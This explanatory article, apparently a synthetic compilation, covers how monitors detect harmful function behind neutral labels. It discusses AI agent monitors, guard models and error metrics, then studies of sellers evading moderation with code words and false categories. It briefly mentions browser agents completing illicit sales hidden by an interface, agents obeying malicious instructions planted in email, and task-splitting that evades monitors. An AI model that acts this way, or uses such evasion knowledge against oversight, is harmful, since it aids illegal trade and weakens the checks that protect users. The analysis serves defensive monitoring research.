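# Detecting harmful function behind neutral labels in AI agent activity

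## What a monitor can look at: words, context and behaviour

Detecting harmful function behind neutral labels is a problem in content moderation and, more recently, in AI safety. A label is the name, description or category under which someone presents a listing, tool, message or task. Function is what the thing does or what people use it for, which can differ from what the label suggests. For example, drug sellers on social media use innocuous words for their goods, so a filter that searches for explicit drug terms finds nothing. The problem now also affects AI agents that trade goods, install tools and run errands for people, because the listings they read and the tools they install may have incomplete or false labels.

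### An ordinary agent run

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request to an outside program such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The tool's output is added to the conversation, which the model reads at the next step.

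Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees of an AI company let agents trade second-hand goods for them. Each participant first told an interviewing model what they wanted to buy and sell, and no human stepped in after that. The market ran in four parallel versions. In the one that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one of the four versions, a buyer's agent with up to $100 to spend posted a request for any bike. A seller's agent suggested around $75 for a folding bike about ten years old, the buyer's agent offered $55 because the bike needed work, and they settled on $65.

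The trace of a run is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. For the bike sale, the trace would contain the agent's instructions, the posts, the haggling and a confirmation. Very little of this is evidence about the bike itself, because every message could have been the same if the seller had stolen the bike.

An agent platform is a site or registry where agents post, trade or obtain tools. The bike changed hands in a few channels of an office chat program, but platforms can be much larger. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for agents, had over 1.5 million registered accounts roughly two weeks after launch. Other platforms supply agents with new abilities. *MalSkills* (2026) names ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP, public registries where developers and users browse skills written by strangers.

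Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines a skill as an organised folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent can discover and load. According to the documentation of the open standard, Agent Skills, an agent reads only the name and description of each skill at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and may then run the code that came with them. An agent that wants to price a used bike therefore picks its pricing skill by the label, before reading its instructions. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a skill's commands run on the user's machine with the user's own privileges, and their output goes back into the agent's conversation.

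A monitor is a separate system that reads an agent's or a user's activity and flags what looks harmful. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by which part of the trace it reads, when it reads it, and how it converts what it reads into a suspicion score. In their tests, scores ranged from 1 to 10, and the monitor raised a flag when the score reached a threshold chosen by the operator. In the bike sale, one monitor might score each message alone, and another might reread the whole negotiation after every turn. Monitors also differ in what they judge. A content-framed monitor judges whether the messages or requests are harmful, while an action-framed monitor judges whether what the agent is doing is harmful.

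Many monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to mark text as safe or unsafe under a written list of harm categories. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the second version of Meta's Llama Guard reads both the user's prompt and the model's response, gives a verdict on each and names the categories that the text violates. *SalamahBench* (2026) covers some guards that have a middle verdict of "controversial" and some that judge every token, or word fragment, as the model produces it. The written list also limits what guards can flag. For example, the guards that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for an agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

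### One listing, three kinds of evidence

A monitor can use an item's words and category, the meaning of those words in context, and what the item or the agent does. These can differ greatly, as with cream chargers, the small canisters of nitrous oxide that cooks use to whip cream. Some people inhale nitrous oxide, also called laughing gas, to get high. A seller could list the canisters under kitchen supplies as "cream chargers, food grade, for culinary use only".

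The listing's surface semantics, meaning what its words literally say, are about cooking. Its category is permitted, and a filter for drug names would find nothing. Many real listings look similar. The FDA (2025), the US food and drug regulator, warns that inhaling the contents of canisters sold as whipped cream propellant, at Amazon, eBay and Walmart among others, can cause serious harm or death. NBC 5 Investigates (2025), a Chicago television team, found that some online listings carried a culinary-use disclaimer, and found nothing online that barred a sale to a buyer of any age. Such a disclaimer is weak evidence either way, since honest and dishonest kitchen suppliers can both print it.

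Adding words to the filter has limited benefit. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* that sellers get round a list of banned drug terms by substituting or misspelling them. The list also catches innocent uses of ambiguous words such as "speed", which can mean amphetamine but usually refers to how fast something moves. They propose judging whether a word refers to a drug in the sentence where it appears.

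For the cream chargers, context is the rest of the listing and the place where it appears. Health Canada warns that sellers may deceptively label nitrous oxide as whipped-cream chargers. The signs it describes are flavours, containers unusually large for dispensing cream, and sale in shops that wouldn't be expected to stock kitchen supplies. If a smoke shop lists a large blue raspberry tank as a "cream charger", the context suggests the label may be deceptive, even though the same words could describe a kitchen product. This is evidence about the product and the seller, but it doesn't show what any particular buyer will do.

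Behaviour is a better guide to function than labels are. In *Nitrous oxide ban* (2023), the UK government asks retailers to consider the quantity, the time of day and whether the customer keeps coming back. It also asks online sellers to consider what else is in the order, whether the delivery address is credible and whether customer feedback suggests misuse. A large consignment raises little suspicion if it is going to a catering company, but supplying it to a student hall of residence could be reckless, even though the product listing is the same.

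Agents' actions raise the same difficulty. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the interface, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click doesn't show which, and a classifier that reduces each interaction to one number has trouble detecting a pattern across many interactions. The same weakness makes it hard to detect a split task, in which someone divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless alone.

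An earlier paper on disinformation, *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019), makes a similar distinction between the people behind a campaign, their methods and the material they post. One of its cases is Facebook's removal of 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, which the company said was "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". The operators had coordinated through fake accounts. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs in their posts, but Facebook had not needed to judge that content. The paper also observes that any user can read a post and form an opinion, whereas the platform sees far more of the coordination than outsiders do.

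### Three senses of "function"

The claim that a monitor should judge function is ambiguous, because "function" can mean the use someone intends, the capability an item or output provides, or the effect an action has.

The nitrous oxide in a canister can whip cream or intoxicate, whoever holds it. UK law goes by intended use. Since 8 November 2023 it has been an offence to possess the gas in order to inhale it for a high, but not to possess it for catering, dentistry or model rocketry. A supplier commits an offence if they know that someone will probably misuse the gas, or are reckless about whether someone will. An accurately labelled, legal product can therefore go to a buyer whose purpose makes possessing it a crime.

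An order's effects can differ from what the buyer intended. One customer orders a box of cream chargers to get high and never opens it. Another orders a box for a birthday cake, and a flatmate inhales the gas and suffers nerve damage. A monitor that reads orders could reasonably flag the first and miss the second, even though only the second led to an injury.

Research on AI systems tests these senses separately, and a good result on one may not carry over to another. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether a model adjusts its help when benign, ambiguous and malicious requests involve the same capability. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies a related idea to a guard model, whose training data include harmless prompts that share topic and vocabulary with harmful ones and differ only in intent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) moves the judgement to the output. When a user's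 intent is unclear, the model reasons about what a safe answer would contain and so, in effect, about what capability the answer would give the user. *Claude Coke*, by Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026), looks at effects, testing how readily browser agents complete transactions when the interface hides the illicit context. An agent can then help an illegal sale go through.

Intention, capability and effect also call for different evidence. A monitor has to infer an intention from what a user states or from a pattern of conduct, and either can mislead. It can often assess a capability from the output alone, before anyone has acted. To assess an effect, it needs to see the action and its consequences, or at least the tool call that starts them.

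### Counting the errors

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 listings for cream chargers, and 100 come from sellers who know their customers inhale the gas. A monitor flags 170 of the 1,000 listings, with the following invented results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful listings | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless listings | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 170, or about 47 percent. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. If 10 of the 1,000 listings were harmful instead of 100, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 7 percent.

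All of these figures depend on which listings somebody put in the top row before the monitor ran. The example classifies listings by what the seller knows. A labeller who classified them by what buyers did with the gas would fill the row differently, and the monitor would get a different score for the same flags.

The table describes the monitor at one threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false-positive rate, but cannot lower either. AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful listings score 9 and 6, and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2. The harmful listing scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

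A monitor with a good AUC can still perform poorly in use. If the operator in that small example tolerates no false positives, the threshold must be above 7, and the monitor catches only one of the two harmful listings. For this kind of reason, Pramod and colleagues also report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10 percent, assuming that a deployer can audit only a limited amount of harmless traffic. They leave out F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the proportion of harmful traces in the test set.

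*HaloGuard 1.0* separates false positives at the edge of a harmful category from false positives on everyday requests. Flagging a bakery's bulk order of cream chargers is a mistake of the first kind, and flagging a mixing bowl is a mistake of the second. More examples of ordinary kitchenware might fix the second kind but would do little to fix the first.

A marketplace or an agent's operator has to decide which level of evidence should determine what gets flagged, and how many errors of each kind to accept. Two policies, believing every label and dropping the product, need no monitor. Believing every label catches nothing and inconveniences no honest seller. In a letter to retailers, Kean (2026), a US congressman, asks how they verify that buyers of nitrous oxide are legitimate businesses, and whether those that do not verify would remove the product until they can. On the counts above, removal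 would eliminate all 100 harmful listings, along with 900 harmless ones.

Anything more selective takes effort, which increases from words to context to behaviour. A filter can check a title before anyone buys. Context takes more reading and judgement. Behavioural evidence often builds up only after some sales, and someone has to collect and read it. Sumers and colleagues note that human review of traffic which no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services. Even a full record may not be enough when agents operate a computer directly, since *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found such agents substantially harder to monitor than chatbots.

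## How illicit sellers avoid banned words

The simplest monitor is a keyword filter. An operator writes a list of banned terms, and a program blocks any new title, post or search query that contains one. *How to Learn Klingon Without a Dictionary* (Yang, Ma et al., 2017) describes the list that the Chinese search engine Baidu kept at the time. It covered pornography, lotteries, fake bank sites and other underground business, and Baidu automatically removed the sites that matched.

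A banned-word filter compares characters, so a stray space or emoji can prevent a match. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied accounts that repeatedly post the same Chinese text on X, formerly Twitter. They first normalised the text by deleting emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters and removing a few other differences. The most common message then accounted for 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched it exactly before normalisation. Much of the repetitive posting they studied has nothing to do with illicit goods, but a filter for illicit goods faces the same problem.

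Normalising the text doesn't help when the seller uses a different word. Yang and colleagues found 478,879 search terms that led to illegal goods and services. About 90 percent of them contained one of 1,522 core words, often inside a longer phrase such as a question about where to buy something in a particular city. Baidu's staff found that many of the terms were missing from their list and added them. The researchers had identified the terms by searching for each candidate and checking how many of the results were already flagged by existing security tools.

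The sellers' terms are awkward to ban, though the list has only 1,522 words, because some are common words that have a second meaning, as "speed" does.

### Where the offer goes instead

For *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues read samples of 500 posts from each category of illicit goods to see how sellers got past moderation. They identified 108 substitute words, many of which refer to the colour or shape of the goods. At least one of these words appeared in 31 percent of all the illicit posts they had collected. They call this a lower bound, since there must be substitutes they didn't recognise. The other 69 percent contained none of the known substitutes, so a filter for all 108 would have missed most of the posts.

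People also use coded terms in place of banned words when they aren't selling anything. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, and found 13 types of coded term. Unlike a filter, teenagers may learn what the terms mean from their friends.

Other sellers leave the main text harmless and put the offer elsewhere. In one post that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the main text was an innocuous English sentence, while the Chinese username and attached images advertised forged certificates. A filter that read only the main text, or only English, would have missed the offer. Sellers also placed offers in hashtags, account profiles and poll options. Some mixed characters from several languages in one post, though the study doesn't give a rate for this. Many added popular hashtags about football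 or festivals, which bring in readers and may also make a post look ordinary.

The sale usually happens on another service. The researchers extracted 212,689 different contacts from posts and profiles, including 37,621 accounts on messaging apps. In a sample of 200 posts with contacts, sellers disguised the contacts in 59 percent, using code words, emoji, abbreviations or odd formatting.

Contact details are useful evidence because a seller can rename the product but still needs buyers to reach them. Wang and colleagues used shared contact details to group accounts that probably had the same operator, but only 28 percent of the accounts displayed any that their software could extract, and 93.5 percent of the resulting groups contained a single account.

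### Twelve million posts

Wang and colleagues had only limited access to Twitter, so they couldn't inspect every tweet. Instead they built a program that repeated a cycle of searching and classifying:

1. It searched Twitter for hashtags linked to illicit offers, and retrieved up to 100 recent tweets from each suspect account.
2. A classifier marked each tweet or profile as illicit or not. It was a language model that the researchers had trained on 8,408 illicit and 4,773 harmless posts.
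3. The program dropped any search term for which fewer than 1 percent of the results were new illicit posts.
4. It took new hashtags and account names from the posts it had just found, and started again.

The program ran from 1 November 2022 to 23 April 2023. By March it had accumulated 1.28 million search terms, more than Twitter's limits allowed it to use, so the researchers began sampling about 60,000 of them. In total, it scanned over 53 million tweets and found 12.4 million illicit posts. It also found about 580,000 accounts, including those that advertised only in their profiles.

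Pornography and sexual services made up 70 percent of the posts, gambling 13 percent and illegal drugs 8 percent. Almost half were in Chinese and 38 percent in English. The "illicit" category includes gambling and surrogacy, which are legal in some countries. The top 10,000 accounts produced 68 percent of the illicit posts, while 93 percent of the accounts had fewer than ten each.

The researchers then checked whether samples of these posts were still online. The last check, from 29 April to 1 May 2023, gave these results.

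| Week of posting | Approximate age | Still online |
|---|---:|---:|
| 24–30 October 2022 | 26 weeks | 21.5% |
| 31 October–6 November | 25 weeks | 22.1% |
| 5–11 December | 20 weeks | 55.9% |
| 12–18 December | 19 weeks | 71.3% |
| 16–22 January 2023 | 14 weeks | 97.6% |
| 23–29 January | 13 weeks | 97.1% |
| 27 February–5 March | 8 weeks | 93.3% |
| 6–12 March | 7 weeks | 93.0% |

Over 90 percent of the posts were therefore still up after about two months, and almost 80 percent were gone after six. Age can't fully explain this, because the January posts had survived better than the younger March posts.

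### What survival says about evasion

The 90 percent survival rate over two months covers only posts that were online when the program searched. Posts that Twitter blocked at once or removed within hours never entered the sample. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the disguises succeed, and it is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that survival is "likely due to the diverse evasion tactics".

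The researchers also compared short-lived posts with long-lived ones on category, meaning, writing style and account features. The only significant difference they found was how much the account posted. Accounts behind short-lived posts had 379 illicit posts on average, compared with 62 for accounts behind long-lived ones. In 92 percent of cases, a post disappeared because Twitter had suspended the whole account. Twitter seems to have been acting against heavy posting more than against particular words. Consistent with this, Ichikawa and colleagues found in their study of repetitive accounts that X had suspended 97 percent of them, compared with 22 percent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts, although X doesn't publish its reasons.

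The classifier read only text, yet people who checked the tweets it flagged during the search found that 94 percent were illicit. Any changes the sellers had made to their wording didn't hide those posts from a fairly small language model. Twitter may have had a weaker model, a stricter threshold or less interest in posts that weren't in English. A better test of evasion would compare how quickly the platform removed similar offers written in plain words and in substitutes.

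The program's search method also affected its results. The researchers started with fewer than ten hashtags about drugs and pornography, and each round of searching led to posts that shared a hashtag or an account with earlier ones. About 23 percent of the tweets it scanned were illicit. The same classifier flagged between 2.7 and 4.8 percent of tweets in random samples from six days in 2023, which are a better guide to how common illicit posts were. A seller who used no hashtags and had no link to a known account could easily have escaped the search, so the shares for each category and language describe only the posts it could reach. Illicit posts had a median of five hashtags and other posts had none, but this difference may partly reflect the search method, since hashtags were one of the two ways of finding posts.

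Wang and colleagues report that the classifier's recall on random tweets is 99.4 percent, but this figure also needs correcting. They apparently checked 500 flagged and 500 unflagged tweets, which would mean the classifier missed about three offers among the unflagged ones. Unflagged tweets make up about 96 percent of the real stream, so at that rate the missed offers would be almost 0.6 percent of all tweets, compared with the roughly 3.6 percent that the classifier caught. Recall on the real stream would then be about 86 percent. Three tweets are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true figure is probably well below 99 percent.

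Later work supports the suspicion that the classifier had learned one kind of post. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) found that its recall was 76 percent on an equal mixture of tweets and illicit advertising from search engines. They also tried a general-purpose language model that reads a few labelled examples before judging each post. Reviewers judged 62 percent of the tweets that only the general model flagged to be illicit or borderline, often because the wording was implicit. However, nearly a third of all the tweets that the general model flagged were harmless.

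### Code words for ivory in four languages

If sellers in different countries use the same code words, investigators can share one translated list. Alfino and Roberts (2018), in *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, tested whether they do on eBay, which has banned ivory since 2009. Searching for "ivory" is of limited use because the word also names a colour. They started with 30 English code words and phrases compiled by a wildlife charity, kept 19, and translated them into French, Italian and Spanish. In January and February 2017 they searched the antiques sections of eBay's British, French, Italian and Spanish sites. They did not publish the terms, to avoid compromising enforcement.

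The searches produced 15,152 adverts. Sellers can misdescribe a material, so the researchers checked the photographs for Schreger lines, a pattern found in elephant ivory. They identified 183 ivory items from 113 sellers. This is probably an undercount, since many adverts had too few photographs to show the lines, or only poor ones.

The code words would have made a very imprecise filter. Ivory accounted for 1.1 percent of the adverts examined on the British site, 1.4 percent on the French and Italian sites and 6.4 percent on the Spanish one. A marketplace that removed every match would have removed dozens of other antiques for each piece of ivory. The list was more useful for an investigator willing to look at photographs, particularly because six of the 19 terms accounted for nearly 80 percent of the finds.

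The terms that turned up more ivory items in one country tended to do so in the others. Alfino and Roberts ranked the terms by the number of ivory items each one turned up, and compared the rankings using a correlation in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlations were 0.80 to 0.88 among France, Italy and Spain, and 0.60 to 0.70 between the UK and those countries.

This is good evidence that a translated list can work, but weaker evidence that sellers in four countries share a code. The researchers had dropped terms without a reliable translation, which removed the ones least likely to be shared across languages. They also couldn't find a code word that existed only in Italian, because every term came from an English list. The counts for the four sites add up to 225, more than the 183 separate items, so some items must have appeared on more than one site, which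 alone could make the rankings more alike.

Whether a code word works in other languages probably depends on what it is based on. A word that describes an object's colour or shape can work in any language, as can an emoji, but a pun usually works in only one. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese sellers used both kinds to disguise their contact details, referring to messaging apps by words that sound like the apps' names or by pictures that resemble their icons. Terms can also spread without translation. One Chinese hashtag containing a city's name led to 16,334 illicit posts in ten languages.

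### Product listings that hide their claims

Sellers of permitted goods also avoid banned words. Chinese advertising law, for example, restricts claims about products for weight loss, height growth or sexual health, so a seller may split a prohibited phrase, replace it with a euphemism or crop the picture. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such listings to test whether language models still recognise the claim.

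The researchers collected 25,380 texts and 48,000 images from real shopping sites in six product categories, and removed duplicates. They then grouped similar items and sampled from each group, so that no common type of listing would dominate. Several models of different sizes classified each item, and the researchers threw out any item on which all the models agreed. Experts in advertising law labelled the rest without seeing the models' answers. Where an expert's label differed from the predictions of the three best models, the expert labelled the item again, and if the disagreement persisted, five experts decided. The finished set has 2,833 texts and 13,961 images.

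Removing the items the models agreed on makes the test harder than ordinary moderation, so its scores don't estimate how often a model would fail on a live site. The removed items may also include some of the best disguises, because the models could have agreed on a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues tested 26 models and scored them in two ways. Full accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model names exactly the violations that the experts named. Partial accuracy requires the model to name at least one of them. "No violation" is one of the possible answers, so neither score separates missed violations from false alarms. The following were the best results when each model received only the rules for the relevant product category.

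| | Best model, partial | Experts, partial | Best model, full | Experts, full |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text | 54.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | 69.3% | 31.6% (GPT-4.1) | 57.0% |
| Images | 58.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 69.2% | 27.0% (GPT-4o) | 51.4% |

The three experts in the table labelled the set independently, and they fully matched the official answer only a little over half the time. Xu and colleagues cite substantial agreement among the experts as evidence that the labels are sound. Even so, a model that scored 60 percent might be doing as well as the rules allow.

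Much of the difficulty came from the rules. In a second version of the test, the researchers merged overlapping rules into a single list of 26 categories and gave the models the whole list. With the same listings, GPT-4o's full accuracy on images rose from 27 to 58 percent. The researchers also sorted 100 of GPT-4o's errors by cause. In 79, the model had identified the relevant content but found no rule for it or misinterpreted the rule. Another 17 were due to missing, altered or distorted content. Disguise was therefore a smaller obstacle for GPT-4o than its low scores suggest.

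Newer models do only slightly better on this benchmark. *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alibaba's security laboratory, gives full accuracy on a held-out portion of the images, averaged over the first version of the test and two forms of the second. GPT-5.4 scored 50.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.9 and Kimi K2.5 scored 53.4. The original image results, averaged the same way, are about 48 for GPT-4o and 45 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the comparison is rough because those results cover all the images. Alibaba's own 32-billion-parameter model scored 58.9, but part of its lead may come from familiarity with these particular rules and listings, because Alibaba trained it on the rest of the benchmark's images.

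## How illicit sellers avoid banned categories

A platform can also moderate by category, applying rules based on what the seller declares the product to be. A marketplace might ban ivory, require a licence for medicine and allow kitchenware. Checking the declaration requires examining the product, or at least its photographs. A seller can avoid the rule with one false declaration, without using a banned word or a code word, because the listing can be a plain description of a permitted product. An agent that picks a skill by its description relies on a similar declaration.

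### Ivory sold as bone

When Alfino and Roberts searched eBay for ivory, they could find only adverts that contained terms on their list. Venturini and Roberts (2020), in *Disguising Elephant Ivory as Other Materials in the Online Trade*, instead searched for netsuke, small Japanese carvings often made from ivory. They searched the antiques section of eBay's British site for "netsuke" on 17 March 2018 and kept 3,214 adverts after discarding duplicates and related goods such as books.

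Each advert had a field for the primary material. The researchers compared the seller's entry with the photographs, looking for the Schreger lines found in elephant ivory. They classed a carving as likely ivory if the lines were clear. They classed it as suspected ivory if the lines were faint, or if the colour and texture looked like ivory but the photographs were too poor to show any lines. Each group had 72 carvings, and together they made up 4.5 percent of the adverts.

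| Material the seller declared | Adverts | Likely ivory | Suspected ivory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bone or antler | 512 | 42 | 30 |
| None given | 201 | 18 | 25 |
| Anything else | 2,501 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 3,214 | 72 | 72 |

Only one seller in the sample declared ivory, and that seller misspelled it. About three quarters of the likely ivory pieces were listed as another material, and the sellers of the rest left the material field blank. A blank field was about as strong a sign of ivory as the word "bone". Likely ivory appeared in 9 percent of adverts with a blank field and 8 percent of those that said "bone".

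"Bone" was often an unreliable description. The researchers confirmed the material for only 43 percent of the carvings declared as bone or antler. Another 22 percent looked like other kinds of ivory, including mammoth, whale and walrus. Some sellers may have been unable to tell the difference, and some were selling artificial materials as bone, perhaps to make them seem more valuable. Misdescription was therefore more common than deliberate concealment, which the study couldn't measure.

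The identifications are also uncertain, because nobody handled the carvings. When two researchers independently graded 100 of the adverts, they agreed on 11 of the 17 that they identified as elephant ivory. After discussing their differences, they graded again and agreed on 14.

A month later, the researchers checked the 72 likely ivory pieces again. Sellers had sold 38 of them and relisted 16, and only one had disappeared before its sale ended. Eight other adverts had vanished before the researchers could examine the pictures. If all eight were for likely ivory, the removal rate would be 9 out of 80, or 11 percent. eBay's own removal rate may be even lower, because the researchers couldn't tell whether eBay or the seller had taken an advert down.

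The false declarations probably weren't the only reason the adverts survived, because four sellers openly entered materials such as ivory, tusk, walrus or whale, and all four adverts were still up after a month. In a statement reported by WRAL TechWire, eBay replied that it had blocked or removed over 265,000 listings under its animal products policy in two years. Roberts asked for independent verification. The two sets of figures are compatible, since adverts that eBay blocked at upload would never have entered the sample, but a count of removals doesn't show what share of ivory listings eBay caught.

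Other details of an advert may be harder to falsify than the stated material. Venturini and Roberts cite work in which Hernandez-Castro and Roberts identified potentially illegal ivory with 93 percent success from data such as postage costs and the seller's feedback score.

### Payments under a false merchant code

Card payments also depend on a declared category. Every business that takes cards has a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the type of goods or services it sells. Banks use the code to assess the risk of a transaction and processors use it to set fees, according to *The ultimate guide to merchant category codes (MCCs) and why they matter* by The Payments Association, an industry body.

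Some merchant category codes (MCCs) bring extra duties for the acquirer, the bank that handles the merchant's card payments. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), an acquirer must register online merchants that use the codes for gambling, pharmacies or tobacco, among others, and pay $500 a year for each. Recreational cannabis sellers in Canada must be registered "regardless of MCC", so the duty depends on what they sell.

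In transaction laundering, a business that couldn't get approval to accept card payments under its true description runs them through an account approved for something else. *Two Architects Of Fraudulent Scheme Sentenced For Processing Over $150 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2021) describes how two men helped a cannabis delivery company pass its sales through sham merchants that supposedly sold goods such as face cream, diving gear and dog products. The merchants' category codes included stenographic services and piano shops. A jury convicted both men of bank fraud, and the judge sentenced them to 30 and 15 months in prison.

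None of the website names listed for the payments referred to cannabis. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, Bank of America testified that it looked for cannabis sales by screening merchant names, but that could hardly have worked here. The buyers knew what they were ordering, so they had little reason to complain. But prosecutors said the defendants worried that customers would not recognise the names on their card statements and would call their banks and reveal what they had bought.

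In another case, the Justice Department alleged that defendants used more than 100 sham merchants with false codes to get over $150 million in card payments processed. The FDA reported that two executives of Allied Wallet, a payment processor, later pleaded guilty.

A merchant can also lie about who it is. In *Humboldt Merchant Services*, the US consumer regulator, the FTC (2026), alleges that the processor handled payments for more than 1,000 shell companies fronting for billing scams. The trade publication Payments Dive, citing the lawsuit, puts the total at about $100 million between 2021 and 2023. The arrangement could help a business that banks had flagged for fraud get past their checks. Humboldt settled for $12 million without admitting wrongdoing. These official figures show the size of individual cases but not how common laundering is.

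### How card networks look for laundering

In *Stopping scam sites* (2025), Mastercard advises acquirers to check that a merchant's code matches its goods and to review the websites of newer merchants. Both checks can catch a careless mismatch. In the cannabis case, however, the sham merchants had websites offering the kinds of goods they claimed to sell, so a reviewer would have been comparing a false code with a false website.

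An investigator can get better evidence by making a test purchase from a suspect shop and seeing which merchant account receives the money. G2 Risk Solutions, a company that sells such monitoring, says it uses test transactions to trace payments and has analysts confirm the findings. A test purchase can link a shop to an account regardless of what either is described as selling, but the investigator has to find the shop first.

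Mastercard also recommends watching for sudden spikes in sales, suspicious refunds and inconsistent average purchases. Since July 2026 it has required acquirers to start investigating within 72 hours when certain signs of a scam appear. Equifax (2026), which sells services for meeting the requirement, lists the triggers in *Beyond Compliance*. For a merchant with six months of history or less, one trigger is refunds and disputed payments above 5 percent of purchases over 30 days. Another is scam reports from two card-issuing banks. These signs depend largely on customers who feel cheated, so they are likely to miss a prohibited business whose customers get what they ordered.

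The available evidence on how well these signals work comes from the industry. Hyman (2026), a communications director at Mastercard, reports in *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* that a new risk indicator detected about 80 percent of the risky merchants one bank identified in a pilot, many of them as early as 90 days before the bank first raised the alarm. The 80 percent figure measures recall only against merchants the bank itself identified, and Hyman gives no false-positive rate. The pilot covered risky merchants generally, so the result may not carry over to laundering.

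Mastercard uses fines to make acquirers look for violations themselves. Its rules allow a fine of $200,000 for each merchant whose illegal sales an acquirer processed, or $2,500 a day if the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before it was notified. An acquirer that had hired an approved monitoring service may have its fine reduced by 75 percent if the service missed the violation but the sales stop within two business days. In a laundering case, an acquirer without monitoring for laundering gets no reduction.

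In Brazil, Mastercard also has a programme that penalises wrong category codes, whether or not the sales are illegal. A card-issuing bank can report a merchant it believes has the wrong code. If Mastercard agrees, the acquirer may have to pay up to 150,000 reais for a first violation, depending on the volume of sales. If Mastercard rejects the claim, the reporting bank pays 25,000 reais. This fee discourages false accusations but probably also deters banks from reporting cases they can't prove.

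### Objects that the law defines by use

Some laws define an object by its use, so they don't rely on the seller's category. The *Drug paraphernalia* section of the U.S. Code (21 U.S.C. 863) makes it a crime to sell equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" in making or taking illegal drugs. It lists 15 kinds of item as examples, including bongs and cocaine freebase kits. It exempts items traditionally intended for tobacco and sold in the normal course of lawful business.

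For anything else, a court can consider eight listed factors as well as any other relevant evidence:

- instructions provided with the item
- descriptive materials that explain or depict its use
- national and local advertising
- how the seller displays it
- whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of similar goods, such as a licensed tobacco dealer
- what share of the business's total sales it accounts for
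- what legitimate uses it has in the community
- expert testimony about its use

The first three factors rely mostly on the seller's own words, which can mislead. The Justice Department warns that marijuana pipes and bongs often carry a false disclaimer saying they are only for tobacco. The culinary disclaimer on a canister of nitrous oxide is similar. The other factors let a court also consider the rest of the shop and how people use the item.

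In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "primarily intended" in an earlier version of the statute with the same definition. Police had searched an Iowa business that sold bongs, scales and substances for diluting drugs. The owner argued that the phrase referred to the seller's state of mind, but the Court held that it refers to an item's likely use. The Court's reasons included the eight factors, which generally concern how people actually use the item. The factors also leave out the seller's statements about intent, which were included in a model law on which Congress had based the statute.

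The Court still required the prosecution to prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the item with drugs, but not that the seller knew what any particular customer would do. The Court reasoned that requiring proof that the seller wanted customers to take drugs would be too lenient on sellers, because someone selling bongs may not care what happens to them after the sale.

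Under this test, the same object can be legal in one shop and illegal in another. Scales generally aren't designed for drugs, but the Court said the scales in a particular store could qualify as drug paraphernalia because of how the store displays and sells them. But a box of paper clips doesn't become paraphernalia just because one customer remarks that they would make good holders for a marijuana cigarette.

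Justice Scalia, joined by two others, agreed with the result but thought the seller's intention should also be enough to make an item drug paraphernalia. Under his view, a shopkeeper who explains to a customer how to take drugs with a drinking straw would be selling paraphernalia. The majority considered the shop and its customers as a whole, while Scalia would also have allowed a single conversation to decide the question. A monitor that judges function faces the same choice between typical use and the use in one transaction.

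Export controls combine lists of goods with rules about their use. The main US export regulations include a control list that describes goods by their technical characteristics, so an exporter can check a product's specifications against it. Separate end-use rules can require a licence for an unlisted product if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in, say, a nuclear weapons programme. An ordinary pump could therefore need a licence for one customer but not for another, and the exporter needs information about the buyer to tell which.

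### Whether tests of use are too unpredictable

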